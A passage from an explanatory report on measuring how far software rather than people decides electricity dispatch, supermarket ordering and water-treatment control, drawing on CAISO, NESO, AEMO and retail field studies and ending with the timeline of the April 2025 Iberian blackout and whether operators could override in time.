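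| Commit plants to run | Hours to a day | Optimisation software | Adjust the forecast, add plants |

If a tree falls on a high-voltage line, a protective relay detects the surge of current and trips a circuit breaker before anyone can react. Relays make 100 per cent of these decisions, and they made nearly all of them long before grids had computers. Engineers choose the settings in advance, such as how much current counts as a fault.

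Automatic generation control works over seconds. A computer in the control centre compares the power flowing in and out of its area with the schedule, adds a correction for frequency, and signals some plants and batteries to produce more or less. Suppose an American grid area is scheduled to export 500 megawatts but is exporting 450, and the frequency has fallen from 60 hertz to 59.98. If the area must contribute 100 megawatts for every tenth of a hertz that frequency falls, it must add 20 megawatts to the 50 missing from its exports, so the computer signals for 70 more. Britain has no central signal of this kind and pays plants and batteries to respond to frequency by themselves.

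Some gas plants start slowly, so the operator has to commit them, or decide ahead of time that they will run. Software proposes these commitments too, but people have more time to check them than they do for faster decisions.

Dispatch needs its own figure, because it is the fastest of these decisions in which a person can still plausibly disagree with the software. A figure that combined all these decisions would not show whether people or machines decide dispatch. If generation control sends a signal every four seconds, it sends 21,600 rounds of signals a day, compared with 288 rounds of five-minute dispatch. Even if people made every dispatch decision, the automated share of the total would be nearly 99 per cent.

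### What the software solves

The dispatch problem is to meet demand at the lowest cost without overloading anything. If plant *i* produces *p*ᵢ megawatts at a cost of *c*ᵢ per megawatt-hour, and demand is *D*, the software has to

minimise the sum of *c*ᵢ × *p*ᵢ over all plants,

while the outputs add up to *D*, each plant stays between its minimum and maximum output, and the flow on each line stays within its limit. The day-ahead version also decides whether each plant is on or off, and includes the cost of starting it.

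Suppose two plants can each produce up to 150 megawatts. Plant A costs €30 per megawatt-hour and plant B costs €70. Demand is 200 megawatts. The software runs A at its full 150 megawatts and gets the remaining 50 from B, at a cost of (150 × 30) + (50 × 70) = €8,000 an hour.

Now suppose a crew is working on the line from plant A, so the line can safely carry only 110 megawatts this afternoon. The operator knows this, but the software still has the usual limit of 150. She limits A to 110 and raises B to 90, which costs (110 × 30) + (90 × 70) = €9,600 an hour. Anyone who looks only at prices will conclude that she wasted €1,600 an hour by passing over 40 megawatts of cheaper power.

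She could have typed the new limit into the software instead, and it would have returned 110 and 90. The cost, the flows and the human judgement would be the same, but there would be no departure from the software's answer to count. Any measure of human control over dispatch therefore has to cover what people put into the software as well as what they do with its results.

### Interventions in California and Australia

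The California Independent System Operator (CAISO) runs the grid for about 80 per cent of the state's demand. When its operators think the market software's results won't keep the grid reliable, they can instruct a plant directly, which CAISO calls exceptional dispatch. Exceptional dispatch came to 156,062 megawatt-hours in January 2026, according to CAISO's *Market Manual Adjustment*. Planned transmission outages accounted for 68.5 per cent of it, tests of generating units for 15.9 per cent and voltage support for 8.7 per cent. CAISO issues these instructions mainly to deal with limits the software doesn't model, like the one on the line from plant A.

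That is roughly 1 per cent of the electricity used in the area that month. CAISO's *Market Performance and Planning Forum* (2026) reports wholesale costs of $1.50 billion for January to March, or $31.49 per megawatt-hour, which implies demand of about 47.6 million megawatt-hours. With CAISO's figures for February and March added, exceptional dispatch for the quarter was 426,906 megawatt-hours, or 0.9 per cent of that demand. January's volume alone was 0.8 per cent of average monthly demand in 2024, calculated from the annual total in CAISO's *Key Statistics* (2026).

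CAISO's market monitor reports a lower figure. Its *2025 Annual Report on Market Issues and Performance* (2026) puts exceptional dispatch at 0.41 per cent of demand in 2025, up from 0.34 per cent in 2024. The annual and monthly reports define the volume differently, so the gap between their figures is not evidence that interventions doubled in January. The monthly volume also varies a lot, and by April it had fallen to 85,761 megawatt-hours.

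For much of this energy, operators were not overriding the software's price-based decisions. In the monitor's figures for 2025, 59 per cent came from plants running at minimum output because operators had told them to start or stay on. Another 28 per cent would probably have been cheap enough to run anyway. The remaining 13 per cent, about 0.05 per cent of demand, cost more than the market price. The main reason operators gave for these more expensive instructions was unit testing, mostly of new plants not yet in commercial operation.

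Operators also influence the 99 per cent of California's dispatch that comes from software, because they change the demand forecast that the software works from. In 2025 they added an average of about 1,400 megawatts to the forecast for the fifteen-minute market between six and seven in the evening, when solar output fades. That is around 6 per cent of the area's average demand. The software then scheduled more supply than it would have under the original forecast, and none of that extra supply counted as exceptional dispatch.

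These adjustments nearly disappeared last winter. CAISO ran a pilot to find out why operators were making them and to address the causes. In January and February 2026 the average adjustment at peak hours was 50 megawatts, down from 1,400 in the same months of 2025, and operators made adjustments about 1 per cent of the time. CAISO describes the quarter as relatively quiet, so the old adjustments may have been mostly unnecessary in winter. Summer evenings are a harder test. Hildebrandt (2026), in *Department of Market Monitoring update*, reported that from May to July operators made significantly fewer adjustments of a different kind, to the demand figure used in a day-ahead check on whether enough plants will be running.

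In the Californian pilot, one of the main ways in which people shaped dispatch shrank by 96 per cent, while exceptional dispatch remained at around 1 per cent of demand. Tracking only exceptional dispatch would have missed this fall in human control.

CAISO's operators can also block the software's instructions. They review the results of each five-minute run before plants receive them, and the share of runs they block is the closest measure in CAISO's data of how often people override the software. The market monitor reports that the number of blocked runs rose by about a third in 2025, but its chart for 2023 to 2025 shows no quarter above roughly 90. A quarter has about 26,000 runs, so operators blocked fewer than one in 250.

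Operators can also block individual instructions to start or stop a plant. In 2025, 63 per cent of the instructions they blocked were orders to shut down. This may be because stopping a plant by mistake could leave the grid short of power, while leaving one running by mistake only costs money. Most of the reasons the monitor lists for blocking are faults that a person can spot from outside the model. For example, faulty meter readings can lead the software to stop a plant that should keep running, and the software handles pumped-storage plants badly because it doesn't include all their characteristics.

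Software can also block a result automatically if the result crosses a set threshold, such as demand appearing to halve within five minutes. An override share should exclude these automatic blocks, as well as runs that fail. CAISO logged 20 market disruptions in January 2026, including seven on the day it installed a software patch, and 63 in April.

The Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO), which operates Australia's main grid, has a similar power under another name. It runs its optimisation every five minutes and can direct a plant to operate when the market's result would leave the grid insecure. It has used this power mostly in South Australia, to keep gas plants running on windy or sunny days when prices are too low for them. The heavy spinning generators in those plants help hold the voltage steady, which many wind and solar farms do less well.

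AEMO works out in advance which combinations of gas plants are enough to keep South Australia secure, so a direction often applies a standing rule to the day's conditions. A person issues the direction, but a program with the same list could probably do it. The number of directions is therefore a better guide to how often the market result would not keep the system secure than to how much judgement people exercise.

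### What Britain's skip rate counts

In Britain, owners schedule their own plants, and the National Energy System Operator (NESO) corrects the total shortly before delivery. It does this mainly through the Balancing Mechanism, a market in which owners of plants and batteries offer prices for producing more or less. NESO skips an offer when that offer is available but it accepts a more expensive one. The operator who held back plant A would have skipped 40 megawatts.

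The skip rate is the share of balancing energy that NESO skips in this way. It fell from 43 per cent in January 2025 to 32 per cent that December, according to *Positive progress on skip rates and next steps* by Craig Dyke, NESO's director of system operations. In *Skip Rate Reduction Target* (2026), he set a goal of 30 per cent on average for January to June 2026. These percentages are much larger than California's 1 per cent because they are shares of the corrections, which are only a small part of all electricity, and because they leave out actions that NESO takes to manage limits on the network.

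Batteries may not have shared in the improvement. Modo Energy's *Battery skip rates in the Balancing Mechanism are worsening in 2026* (2026) reports that batteries offered NESO more than twice as much energy from June to August as in the same months of 2025. NESO took almost exactly as much as it had the year before, so the share it accepted must have roughly halved. Modo Energy sells analysis to battery investors, who lose money from skips. Its figures don't contradict Dyke's, because Dyke's cover all technologies and stop in December.

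The skip rate compares NESO's choice with the cheapest offer, whereas an override share would compare it with what the software proposed. A skip therefore doesn't show that an engineer overruled the software, and the two measures can differ widely. Suppose software proposes 100 actions of equal size, 32 of which aren't the cheapest available. If an engineer approves them all, the skip rate is 32 per cent and the override share is zero. If she instead replaces 20 of the 32 with the cheapest option, the skip rate falls to 12 per cent and the override share rises to 20 per cent.

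NESO's *Skip Rate RCA Outcomes*, whose main results date from April 2026, tested 25 possible root causes of skips and rated each weak, moderate or strong. A weak cause typically changed the skip rate by less than half a percentage point or affected less than 1 per cent of the energy concerned, while a strong one changed the rate by more than two points or affected more than 5 per cent.

| Possible cause of skips | Rating |
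|---|---|
| Plants held ready to respond to frequency | Strong |
| Plants under contract as reserves | Strong |
| Choosing a dearer offer in one zone over a cheaper one in another | Strong |
| Dispatch software and its advice | Moderate |
| Spare capacity kept for the evening peak | Moderate |
| Decisions of individual engineers | Weak |
| Errors in forecasting demand | Weak |

The strong effect of frequency response is partly an artefact of the earlier method, which counted plants that NESO was holding ready to respond as cheap offers that had been skipped. NESO has since changed its method to allow for this. Two of the moderate causes are programs, so some skips happen when the engineer follows the software's recommendations exactly.

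NESO found that it makes little difference which engineer is on shift, with a moderate relationship only for engineers who had worked fewer of the shifts in the data. This weak rating doesn't show that human judgement makes little difference, because it only compares engineers with each other. If ten engineers all habitually kept batteries in reserve before the evening peak, the comparison would show no effect, although people had made every one of those decisions. NESO itself lists spare capacity and the choice between zones under "operational discretion", the same heading as the decisions of individual engineers.

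Some skips are deliberate. When a line is full, NESO may have to pay a battery behind it to stop exporting. The battery keeps its charge, so it may try to export again in the next period, and NESO would have to pay again. Each payment can be the cheapest choice at the time and still raise the total bill. NESO's *Skip rates* explains that engineers sometimes pass over such a battery to save money across the whole episode, and that each of these decisions counts as a skip because the method treats each five-minute period separately.

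NESO is considering whether to turn this judgement into a rule. In October 2026 it began consulting on a shortlist of options that includes using generators before batteries behind a full line and limiting how many times a battery can charge and discharge while the line is full. A rule would make decisions more consistent and easier to automate. It might also leave the engineer nothing to decide, even if the outcome was the one she would have chosen.

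NESO already automates part of dispatch. Since December 2023 it has used the Open Balancing Platform to instruct batteries and small plants, which lets an engineer send hundreds of instructions with one command. Between the last quarter of 2023 and the first quarter of 2025, the number of instructions to batteries rose by 1,347 per cent and the energy involved by 425 per cent. The average energy per instruction therefore fell by almost two-thirds, so counting decisions would show automation growing much faster than measuring energy would.

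NESO took more than 200,000 balancing actions in June 2026, according to Dyke, or one every thirteen seconds. A control room could not weigh each one separately. As with the supermarket buyer's machine-written orders, one command that sends 300 instructions could count as a single human decision or as 300 automated ones. Depending on that choice, the automated share could be anywhere from zero to 100 per cent. Publishing the numbers of both commands and instructions would at least show how many instructions each approval covers.

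### Waste or working judgement?

Regulators and market monitors mostly treat departures from the cheapest dispatch order as a cost to reduce, with good reason. A plant owner who knows the operator will need the plant can charge more, and customers pay the difference. Battery owners lose income when NESO skips their batteries without cause. Ofgem, the British energy regulator, told NESO to commission an independent review of how its control room makes these decisions, and CAISO has made reducing its market adjustments a priority.

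Exceptional dispatches added little to costs in California, though. In 2025 they added about $8.4 million, or 0.1% of the $8.45 billion the area spent on wholesale power. They were worth the money if they prevented even one serious power cut.

The British evidence gives little support to the view that a high rate of departures is a sign that people are still checking the software, and that a fall is a sign that they are losing control. Dyke credits the drop in the skip rate to better data, improved operations and changes to systems and processes. NESO also found that a good part of the rate came from how it measured skips, so the rate doesn't measure human judgement.

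NESO has given its engineers a tool that shows them when they are skipping a cheaper offer, and trains them to avoid doing so. This should save money if the engineer had overlooked the offer. But if she had a reason that the tool doesn't take into account, such as a crew working on the line, it puts pressure on her to ignore what she knows. The skip rate doesn't distinguish between these cases.

Recording the reason for each intervention would help more than arguing over whether more or fewer interventions are better. CAISO's operators already log a reason for every exceptional dispatch. If instructions for planned outages fell because engineers had added the outages to the model, people would be using their judgement on the model's inputs instead of its results. If instructions fell while the model stayed the same and outages continued, operators might have stopped checking. Showing whether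 an operator who objected could act in time would require separate evidence.

### Old optimisation and newer AI

Almost all the automation described so far is optimisation, which grid operators have used for decades. People write down the goal and the limits, and the software finds the cheapest answer that satisfies them. Someone who doubts the answer can look up the inputs and solve the problem again. For example, if plant A ran at 110 megawatts, either its limit was 110 or another input explains it.

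In machine learning, by contrast, the program derives its own rules from past data. Grid operators mainly use it for forecasting. NESO has used forecasts from Open Climate Fix, a non-profit that trains neural networks on satellite images to predict solar output a few hours ahead. NESO also hired the consultancy Baringa to analyse its records of skips with machine learning, which in that case was used only after the dispatch decisions had been made.

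Control rooms have begun to try language models as assistants. In 2025 CAISO prepared a pilot of Genie, a generative AI program from the company OATI that reads reports of planned outages, which engineers otherwise search themselves. Planned outages were the reason for more than two-thirds of January's exceptional dispatch, so a program that missed one would affect dispatch without sending any instruction to a plant.

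California's grid has to keep some flexible capacity available in case forecasts are wrong, and a statistical model, a regression on past data, already determines how much the dispatch software must provide. The market monitor found that in 2025 this amount covered the actual errors less often than the intended 97.5 per cent of the time, and that the regression's coefficients were statistically different from zero in only 31 per cent of intervals. The monitor could test the coefficients because a regression has only a few. With a large neural network, it could still compare predictions with outcomes, but it would have a harder time working out why the predictions were wrong.

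Researchers have tried giving AI more authority, mostly in simulation. RTE, which runs the French transmission grid, has organised competitions called Learning to Run a Power Network, in which software agents learn to prevent overloads by rerouting power through a simulated grid. Other researchers have proposed agents built on language models that would read the forecasts and outage reports, decide which limits and reserves to include, run the existing optimiser and check the result. In NESO's and CAISO's published accounts of dispatch, engineers still do that job.

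These proposals matter more for control than a faster optimiser would. Suppose an agent reads the maintenance report, changes the limit on the line from plant A to 110 megawatts and runs the software. The optimiser and its share of decisions are unchanged, and exceptional dispatch is zero because nobody had to correct the result. But a program has now decided what the line can carry, which used to be the operator's decision. To detect the change, a tracker would need a log of every adjustment to a limit, forecast or reserve, showing whether a person or a program made it.

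## How much of food distribution and water supply do machines decide?

Supermarkets and water utilities also run software that works from forecasts and limits, but they publish far less about it than grid operators do. No public data series measures the share of grocery orders, lorry loads or pump settings that go ahead without a person's approval. The evidence consists of field studies of store orders, company claims and a few surveys of water utilities.

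### One supermarket order

Suppose a store sells a chilled lasagne, and its software forecasts sales of 20 a day. The store can order daily and each delivery takes two days, so today's order has to last three days, until tomorrow's order arrives. The software sets a reorder point, the stock level below which it orders more:

reorder point = *d* × *t* + *z* × *σ* × √*t*

Here *d* is forecast daily sales, *t* is the number of days to cover, *σ* is the typical daily forecast error, and *z* sets how much spare stock to hold. A *z* of 1.65 should prevent the store from running out about 95 per cent of the time. With that value and an error of 6 a day, the reorder point is 60 + 17 = 77. The store has 34 lasagnes and another 24 are on their way, so it is 19 short of the reorder point. Lasagnes come in cases of 12, so the software orders two cases.

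A manager who expects a quiet week can cut the order to one case. She could also get the same order without an override by lowering the forecast to 15 a day, which reduces the reorder point to 62. A recount of the shelf can also change the order. If ten of the 34 lasagnes are missing, the store is 29 short and needs three cases.

At the warehouse, software combines the order with others and shows workers what to collect and where. Similar software guides workers inside shops. INFORMS's *AI Helps Workers Most When Paired With Experience, New Study Finds* (2026) describes a randomised experiment with nearly 6,000 shoppers for the delivery company Instacart, in which AI advice on routes and product locations raised productivity. Customers had already chosen the groceries, so the software influenced only how the shoppers collected them.

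Routing software then looks for a cheap sequence of stops that fits the lorry's capacity, the stores' delivery times and the driver's hours. A lorry can visit ten stores in more than 3.6 million sequences, so no dispatcher could compare them all.

| Step | What the software produces | What a person can change |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 20 lasagnes a day | Allow for a promotion or local event |
| Stock record | 34 in the store, 24 on the way | Recount the shelf |
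| Store order | Two cases | Confirm, change or cancel it |
| Picking | A list of products and locations | Substitute a product, share out a shortage |
| Lorry route | A sequence of stops | Move a stop, avoid a closed road |

An order counts as automated if it would go through without the manager doing anything. *Inventory record inaccuracy in grocery retailing* (2025) studied 11 stores of a grocer with more than £7 billion in annual sales and shops throughout the UK. The grocer's system places orders automatically, but store managers can adjust them or add their own. Other chains require an employee to confirm each order the system proposes. If managers at both kinds of chain accept everything, the automated decision share is 100 per cent where orders are automatic and zero where an employee must confirm them, although the same food arrives.

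### How often staff change orders

The most detailed count for food comes from an upmarket European supermarket chain where software proposes orders and staff must confirm or adjust each one. Özdemir and Tenhiälä, in *Discretion in Automated Supermarket Replenishment*, analysed 20,787 decisions about packaged meat and ready meals in three stores. The software proposed an order in 11,343 of them. Staff accepted 8,925 of these proposals, lowered 1,780 and raised 638, so they overrode 21 per cent.

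That figure covers one chain's perishables and excludes promotions, so it can't represent supermarkets in general. It also leaves out any orders that staff placed when the software had proposed none. These orders can matter, because *The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022), a field experiment, found that store managers often postponed recommended orders and rushed to order when the system recommended nothing. A tracker should count both the departures from recommended orders and the orders placed without a recommendation.

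American grocery managers seem to order more than AI recommends, whereas staff at the European chain lowered orders almost three times as often as they raised them. The Packer's *AI Cuts Food Waste in the Produce Aisle* summarises a May 2026 report by ReFED, a non-profit that works on food waste. ReFED found that store managers frequently (the article gives no figure) override AI recommendations and order too much, because their employers penalise empty shelves more than spoiled food. Staff at the European chain earned a fixed salary and a bonus based on the store's annual profit, so they had more reason to worry about waste. The direction of overrides may therefore reflect pay as much as what staff know.

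Trust in the software also matters. Walton College's *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?* describes laboratory experiments and about 575,000 observations from a multinational retailer that was changing its forecasting system. After poor performance, managers made larger adjustments when working with AI than with a traditional model. The override share could therefore rise after a change of software even if the forecasts were no worse.

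### Do the changes help?

Store managers sometimes know about costs that ordering software leaves out. *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment* (van Donselaar, Gaur and colleagues, 2010) studied orders, shipments and sales for 19,417 combinations of product and store in five supermarkets. Managers consistently moved orders from busy days to quieter ones. Their changes appeared to improve on the software's advice because it didn't account for the work of unpacking deliveries and filling shelves, or for the extra sales from having more products in stock.

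The researchers then built a method that learned from the managers' changes and adjusted the orders itself. It spread the work more evenly than the managers had, with similar average stock. If a chain adopted it, the override share would fall because the software had learned to make the managers' changes for them. Managers would lose influence only if conditions in the store changed, the software kept following their old habits, and they could no longer correct it.

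In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) found that letting merchants at a retailer of replacement car parts override the software reduced profitability by 5.77 per cent on average. The merchants did better than the software on products whose sales were still growing, but worse on mature and declining ones. This may be because software needs a long sales history, which new products lack. The result is only indirect evidence about groceries, since car parts don't spoil quickly.

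A newer experiment, in a setting closer to food supply, tested how much freedom workers should have to override restocking software. *A Simple Solution to Improving Human Supervision of Algorithms* (Zhao, Han and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 553 workers at a Chinese retailer with more than 59,000 smart vending machines to one of three policies. Some could not override the software, some could override it freely, and some could lower the quantities of at most two products per machine. Free overrides reduced stock by 1.95 per cent but also reduced sales by 1.19 per cent. The two-product limit reduced stock by 1.28 per cent without hurting sales, because workers chose more carefully which products to change.

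Under that policy, a worker who wants to reduce six products can reduce only two. She has less power than a colleague with free overrides, but her changes are better on average. Experienced workers gained most from the limit. A fall in overrides after a company introduces such a limit would be a real loss of veto power, even if sales held up, so a tracker should record the limit as well as the override share.

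Özdemir and Tenhiälä show how a company might decide which changes to the software's orders to forbid. Staff lowered 21 per cent of proposed orders when a product had sold out in the previous week, against 15 per cent otherwise. Sales records can explain this. A shop that sells out of lasagne at lunchtime after selling 14 will record sales of 14, even if customers would have bought 20. An employee who reads 14 as the day's demand will think the software is ordering too much. In their statistical model, the chance of running out after a lowered order was 37 per cent if the product had recently sold out and 15 per cent if it hadn't. The model allows for other differences between products, but staff did not make the changes at random.

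Özdemir and Tenhiälä then used records from two other stores to simulate a ban on lowering orders after a product had sold out. Staff there had lowered 842 orders, and the product then ran out in 154 cases. The ban would have blocked 128 of these changes, but the product had run out after only 51 of them. They still estimate that the ban's benefits would be slightly more than four times its costs. A profit-seeking chain would therefore have good reason to take this decision away from its staff, although they had been right more often than wrong.

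This is a very small-scale example of the competitive pressure that Kulveit and colleagues worry about. The studies measure how overrides affect stock, sales, workload or profit, which are the shop's concerns. None examines whether customers were better off, or whether anyone could have stopped an order that was profitable for the shop but bad for its suppliers.

### Amazon takes the wheel

The best-documented shift of decisions from staff to software is at Amazon. TheWrap's *How Amazon Uses AI to Automate Work at Its Corporate Headquarters*, an excerpt from a book by the journalist Alex Kantrowitz, says the company's leaders began to question in 2012 whether people needed to do its vendor managers' work. Vendor managers decided how much of each product to buy, where to store it and what to pay, and negotiated with suppliers.

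At first the software only gave Amazon's retail staff forecasts. In 2015 the project became "Hands off the Wheel", and senior leaders set high targets for the percentage of the staff's actions that software should complete alone. They discouraged manual changes, some of which needed a more senior manager's approval. Amazon must therefore have had a way to measure its automated decision share, but the book excerpt doesn't give the figure.

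Vendor managers could still override the software, but doing so became harder. A manager could once easily raise an order if a brand was planning an advertising campaign, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Amazon began automating warehouses a while ago* (2018), a Bloomberg report based partly on unnamed current and former employees. Later, managers had to justify any override, and the push to automate made them reluctant to try. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, they kept some formal authority but lost real authority.

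People were still useful for catching errors in the data. After the software produced a poor forecast for white socks, Amazon's director of machine learning ordered a review of its inputs. TheWrap reports that the review found 58,000 colour categories, many created by misspellings and inconsistent names. Standardising them fixed the forecast. Somebody had to notice that white socks should be easy to predict, and a company with few people looking at individual orders has fewer chances to catch such errors.

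Amazon says the purpose of the programme was to free staff to build new products, not to eliminate jobs. On its research site, Amazon Science, the company calls the supply chain system one of the largest and most sophisticated automated decision-making systems in the world. Both are company claims, and neither shows how often people intervene. The accounts also cover Amazon's whole retail business, so they don't show how much of its food buying is automated.

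### What grocers and freight firms disclose

Grocers tend to announce how many products or stores a system covers. Chain Store Age's *Supermarket chain taps AI to improve automated replenishment* (2017) reported that the British chain Morrisons was introducing automated ordering for 26,000 long-life products in all 491 of its stores. Morrisons claimed that out-of-stock products fell by 30 per cent, according to Food Dive. These figures don't show how many of the system's orders staff changed.

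*The secret to smarter fresh-food replenishment?*, by the consultancy McKinsey, comes closer to giving the share of decisions that machines make. It describes an international chain of over 1,000 stores where software took over most of head office's daily ordering decisions for a large fresh-food department, but it doesn't name the chain or define "most".

The highest and oldest claim comes from the German drugstore chain dm, which then had 1,700 shops and said it had automated nearly 100 per cent of its orders, according to RetailWire (2006). The claim appeared alongside comments from the head of dm's software supplier, and drugstores carry little fresh food. If it was accurate, a retailer could automate almost all its ordering long before today's AI.

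Freight is even harder to measure. Amazon says software chooses the type of carrier for each order by balancing cost and speed, but doesn't say how often staff reverse the choice. No haulier or food distributor appears to publish the share of loads it dispatches without human approval. Such a figure would need to specify which decisions it covers, because a company could automate the choice of carrier and still have a person assign the driver.

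Newer systems use AI agents, programs that carry out a series of tasks, to write the purchase orders. *Flowr* (2026) describes such agents for large supermarket chains. They are instructed to refer a product to a person if its forecast has a confidence score below 0.70, no supplier has a reliability score above 0.80, or demand is more than 40 per cent above its four-week average. In one test, the ordering agent flagged two products because their demand forecasts were too uncertain, and prepared all the purchase orders for human review.

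A company that trusted the agent could drop the general review and have people check only the flagged products. Whoever set the thresholds would then decide how many products people checked. If the lasagne has been selling 20 a day, demand of 27 is 35 per cent above average and the order goes through. Demand of 29 is 45 per cent above average, so a person checks the product. Raising the threshold to 50 per cent would let that order through too, without changing the agent or the reviewer's job.

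### Pumps, valves and chemicals

In water supply, machines have made most of the minute-to-minute decisions for decades, using *set points*. A set point is a target or switching level that staff enter and a controller follows. For example, a controller might start a pump when the water in a tower falls to 3 metres and stop it at 5 metres. Another might open a valve when pressure in the pipe beyond it drops below 3 bar and close it a little when pressure rises above that.

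Chemical dosing works similarly. If the set point for chlorine is 2 milligrams per litre and a treatment works supplies 10 million litres a day, the controller adds 20 kilograms a day. When the flow rises to 12 million litres, the controller adds 24 kilograms. A sensor further along measures how much chlorine remains in the water. If the target there is 0.5 milligrams per litre and the reading is 0.4, the controller increases the dose.

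Small industrial computers beside the equipment run these loops. A supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system collects their readings, raises alarms and lets staff change set points or operate a pump directly.

Staff choose the set points, respond to alarms and decide when to take a filter or pump out of service. They still decide which water source to use and how to ration supply in a shortage. When heavy rain muddies a river, an operator may test samples to find the right dose of coagulant, a chemical that makes dirt clump together. Some treatment plants automate parts of this too.

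Counting every controller action would put the automated share of decisions close to 100 per cent at almost any modern waterworks, as counting rapid automatic signals would on a power grid. The share of set-point changes made by software would be more informative. Suppose staff make all 30 changes at a pumping station in June, and in July a program makes 25 of the 30, mostly to fill the tower at night when electricity is cheap. The automated share of set-point changes rises from zero to 83 per cent, although the controllers follow set points just as before.

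### How much AI do water utilities use?

The most useful survey, now a few years old, is *Adoption of Artificial Intelligence in Drinking Water Operations* (Rapp, Capener and Sowby, 2023). It covered a random sample of 49 large American water utilities, of which 12, or 24 per cent, had used some form of AI. Because the sample was small, the true share among large utilities could plausibly have been anywhere from 15 to 38 per cent. The uses were experimental, manual or partial, and in none of them did AI run a waterworks from day to day. Most of the other utilities said they planned to use AI within five years or might do so.

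More recent surveys are less precise about operations. WaterWorld's *The State of Asset Management in Water & Wastewater* (2026) found AI adoption "almost nonexistent" among 100 water professionals, but it covered maintaining and replacing equipment rather than running it. The American Water Works Association (AWWA) surveyed 2,171 water professionals in September and October 2025, according to Water Finance & Management's *Familiar issues top AWWA's State of the Water Industry report*. AWWA describes utilities as "cautiously exploring" AI. Its respondents were volunteers, so its results might not represent the whole industry.

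The engineering firm Black & Veatch reports that six in ten of the more than 600 people in its 2026 survey had a strategy for data or digital tools. Such a strategy could range from electronic maps to software that sets chlorine doses. None of these figures shows how many utilities let AI change a set point, or whether an operator has to approve the change.

Retirements could speed up adoption of the software, regardless of how good it is. Xylem, which sells water technology, says 30 per cent of the American water workforce is expected to retire by 2030. A utility that can't replace an experienced operator may automate her decisions even if it would rather have kept her.

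### Records that could fill the gap

Many supermarkets already hold the data. Özdemir and Tenhiälä obtained each proposal and final order from a customer of a large software provider. *Human-Computer Interactions in Demand Forecasting and Labor Scheduling Decisions* (Kwon, Raman and Tamayo, 2024) used five years of records from a large grocer where managers could override AI forecasts. A software provider with many customers could publish combined figures without identifying any of them, and a competition authority could request the same records during a market inquiry.

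At a minimum, the records would show the number and value of orders sent without approval, approved unchanged, changed and cancelled. Retailers can configure ordering software to block changes or warn staff against them, so the records should also include blocked attempts to change an order, as with Xcel's locked thermostats.

For freight, the records to request are those kept by route-planning software, which can include both the route the software proposed and any changes the dispatcher made. The electronic logs that American lorry drivers must keep for safety regulators would not be enough, because they show when and where a lorry moved but not who chose the route.

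Water utilities could take their figures from SCADA logs if the logs record which person or program made each set-point change. In the United States, the EPA could use the survey of water systems it is preparing to ask whether software changes set points without human approval. State inspectors, who already examine pumps and their controls during routine visits, could check the answers against the logs.

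## Can operators override an automated decision in time?

A log of set-point changes would show how often operators step in, but not whether they could have stopped a bad decision in time. To do so, an operator needs the authority to intervene, information that something is wrong, the competence to choose a better course, enough time to act, and an alternative to switch to.

### Five conditions for an override

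Suppose a faulty sensor at a waterworks reads too low, so the software keeps raising the chlorine dose. The overdosed water will reach the first homes in 40 minutes. The operator notices that a second sensor gives a different reading, works out which sensor is wrong and switches to dosing by hand. All five conditions hold, and the overdosed water never leaves the works.

Changing any one of them would stop her. If only head office may override the software, and head office tells her to leave the dose alone, she lacks authority. If her screen shows only the faulty sensor, she lacks information. If she can see both sensors but has never learned to tell a faulty reading from a real one, she lacks competence. If the water reaches the first homes in five minutes, she lacks time. If the company has removed the manual controls, she can only shut the works, which would cut off water to a town that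 has no other supply.

Xcel's customers in Colorado knew their homes were hot, knew how to work a thermostat, had hours to adjust it and had a cooler setting to choose. They lacked only the authority to change it, because the company had locked the controls.

All five conditions must hold at once. If each held on 90 per cent of occasions, independently of the others, all five would hold together on only 59 per cent. They may also fail together, because an emergency can both leave operators less time and use up the backups.

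Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, discuss a similar idea, meaningful human control, which comes from debates about autonomous weapons. One definition they cite is the capacity to make informed choices in adequate time. They add that the person's choice has to take effect, so a system that accepts an operator's correction and then reverses it would not meet this requirement.

### How much time is left?

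The time condition can be written as a margin:

margin = time until harm − (time to notice + time to decide + time to act)

An override can work only if the margin is positive. If the waterworks operator needs 5 minutes to notice, 10 to decide and 5 to act, her margin is 40 − 20 = 20 minutes. If she also has to wait 25 minutes for a manager's permission, the margin falls to −5 minutes, and the override fails even if the manager agrees.

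The time to act includes any delay between the operator pressing a button and the alternative taking effect. Averages can hide late responses. An operator who usually needs 20 minutes but takes 45 one time in ten will be too late that time. A tracker should therefore report the share of drills that operators finish before the deadline.

### Under 90 seconds in Spain

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. An expert panel investigated for ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, and found many interacting causes. The immediate cause was high voltage. Grids hold voltage down partly by absorbing reactive power, a component of the flow on power lines that delivers no net energy but affects voltage. POWER's *Anatomy of a Blackout* gives this account of the last moments.

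| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 | Voltage starts to rise at many points in Spain |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips, disconnecting 355 MW of generation |
| 12:33:16 | Another 727 MW disconnects near Badajoz |
| 12:33:17–18 | Another 928 MW disconnects in several regions |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France disconnects |

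Automatic protection made most of these decisions. Each plant that disconnected stopped absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further and more plants disconnected. Operators had 79 seconds between the first rise in voltage and the loss of synchronism, and only 22 of those seconds remained when the Granada transformer tripped.

The operators had shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power, which could have helped. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) reports that about 58 per cent of the reactors' capacity was already connected at 12:32. Staff had to switch the rest by hand and ran out of time. If they had needed 30 seconds to notice the problem, 60 to decide and 60 to switch, their margin would have been 79 − 150 = −71 seconds.

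Better information could have let operators start earlier. pv magazine reports that they had no real-time view of the gap between the reactive power the grid needed and what generators were supplying. But even with an earlier warning, they might not have connected more reactors, because they had disconnected some only a few minutes before, when voltage dipped during two episodes of oscillation between 12:03 and 12:22.

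The other options were even slower. Red Eléctrica, the grid operator, asked for more thermal power plants to help control voltage, but the quickest one available needed about 90 minutes to be ready, according to Insurance Journal's *Spain Reveals Details of Chain Reaction That Caused Outage* (2025). To have that plant ready by 12:33, Red Eléctrica would have needed to call it by 11:03, an hour before the first oscillation. It also asked to reduce flows to Portugal, but the Portuguese grid operator agreed to start at 12:45 at the earliest.

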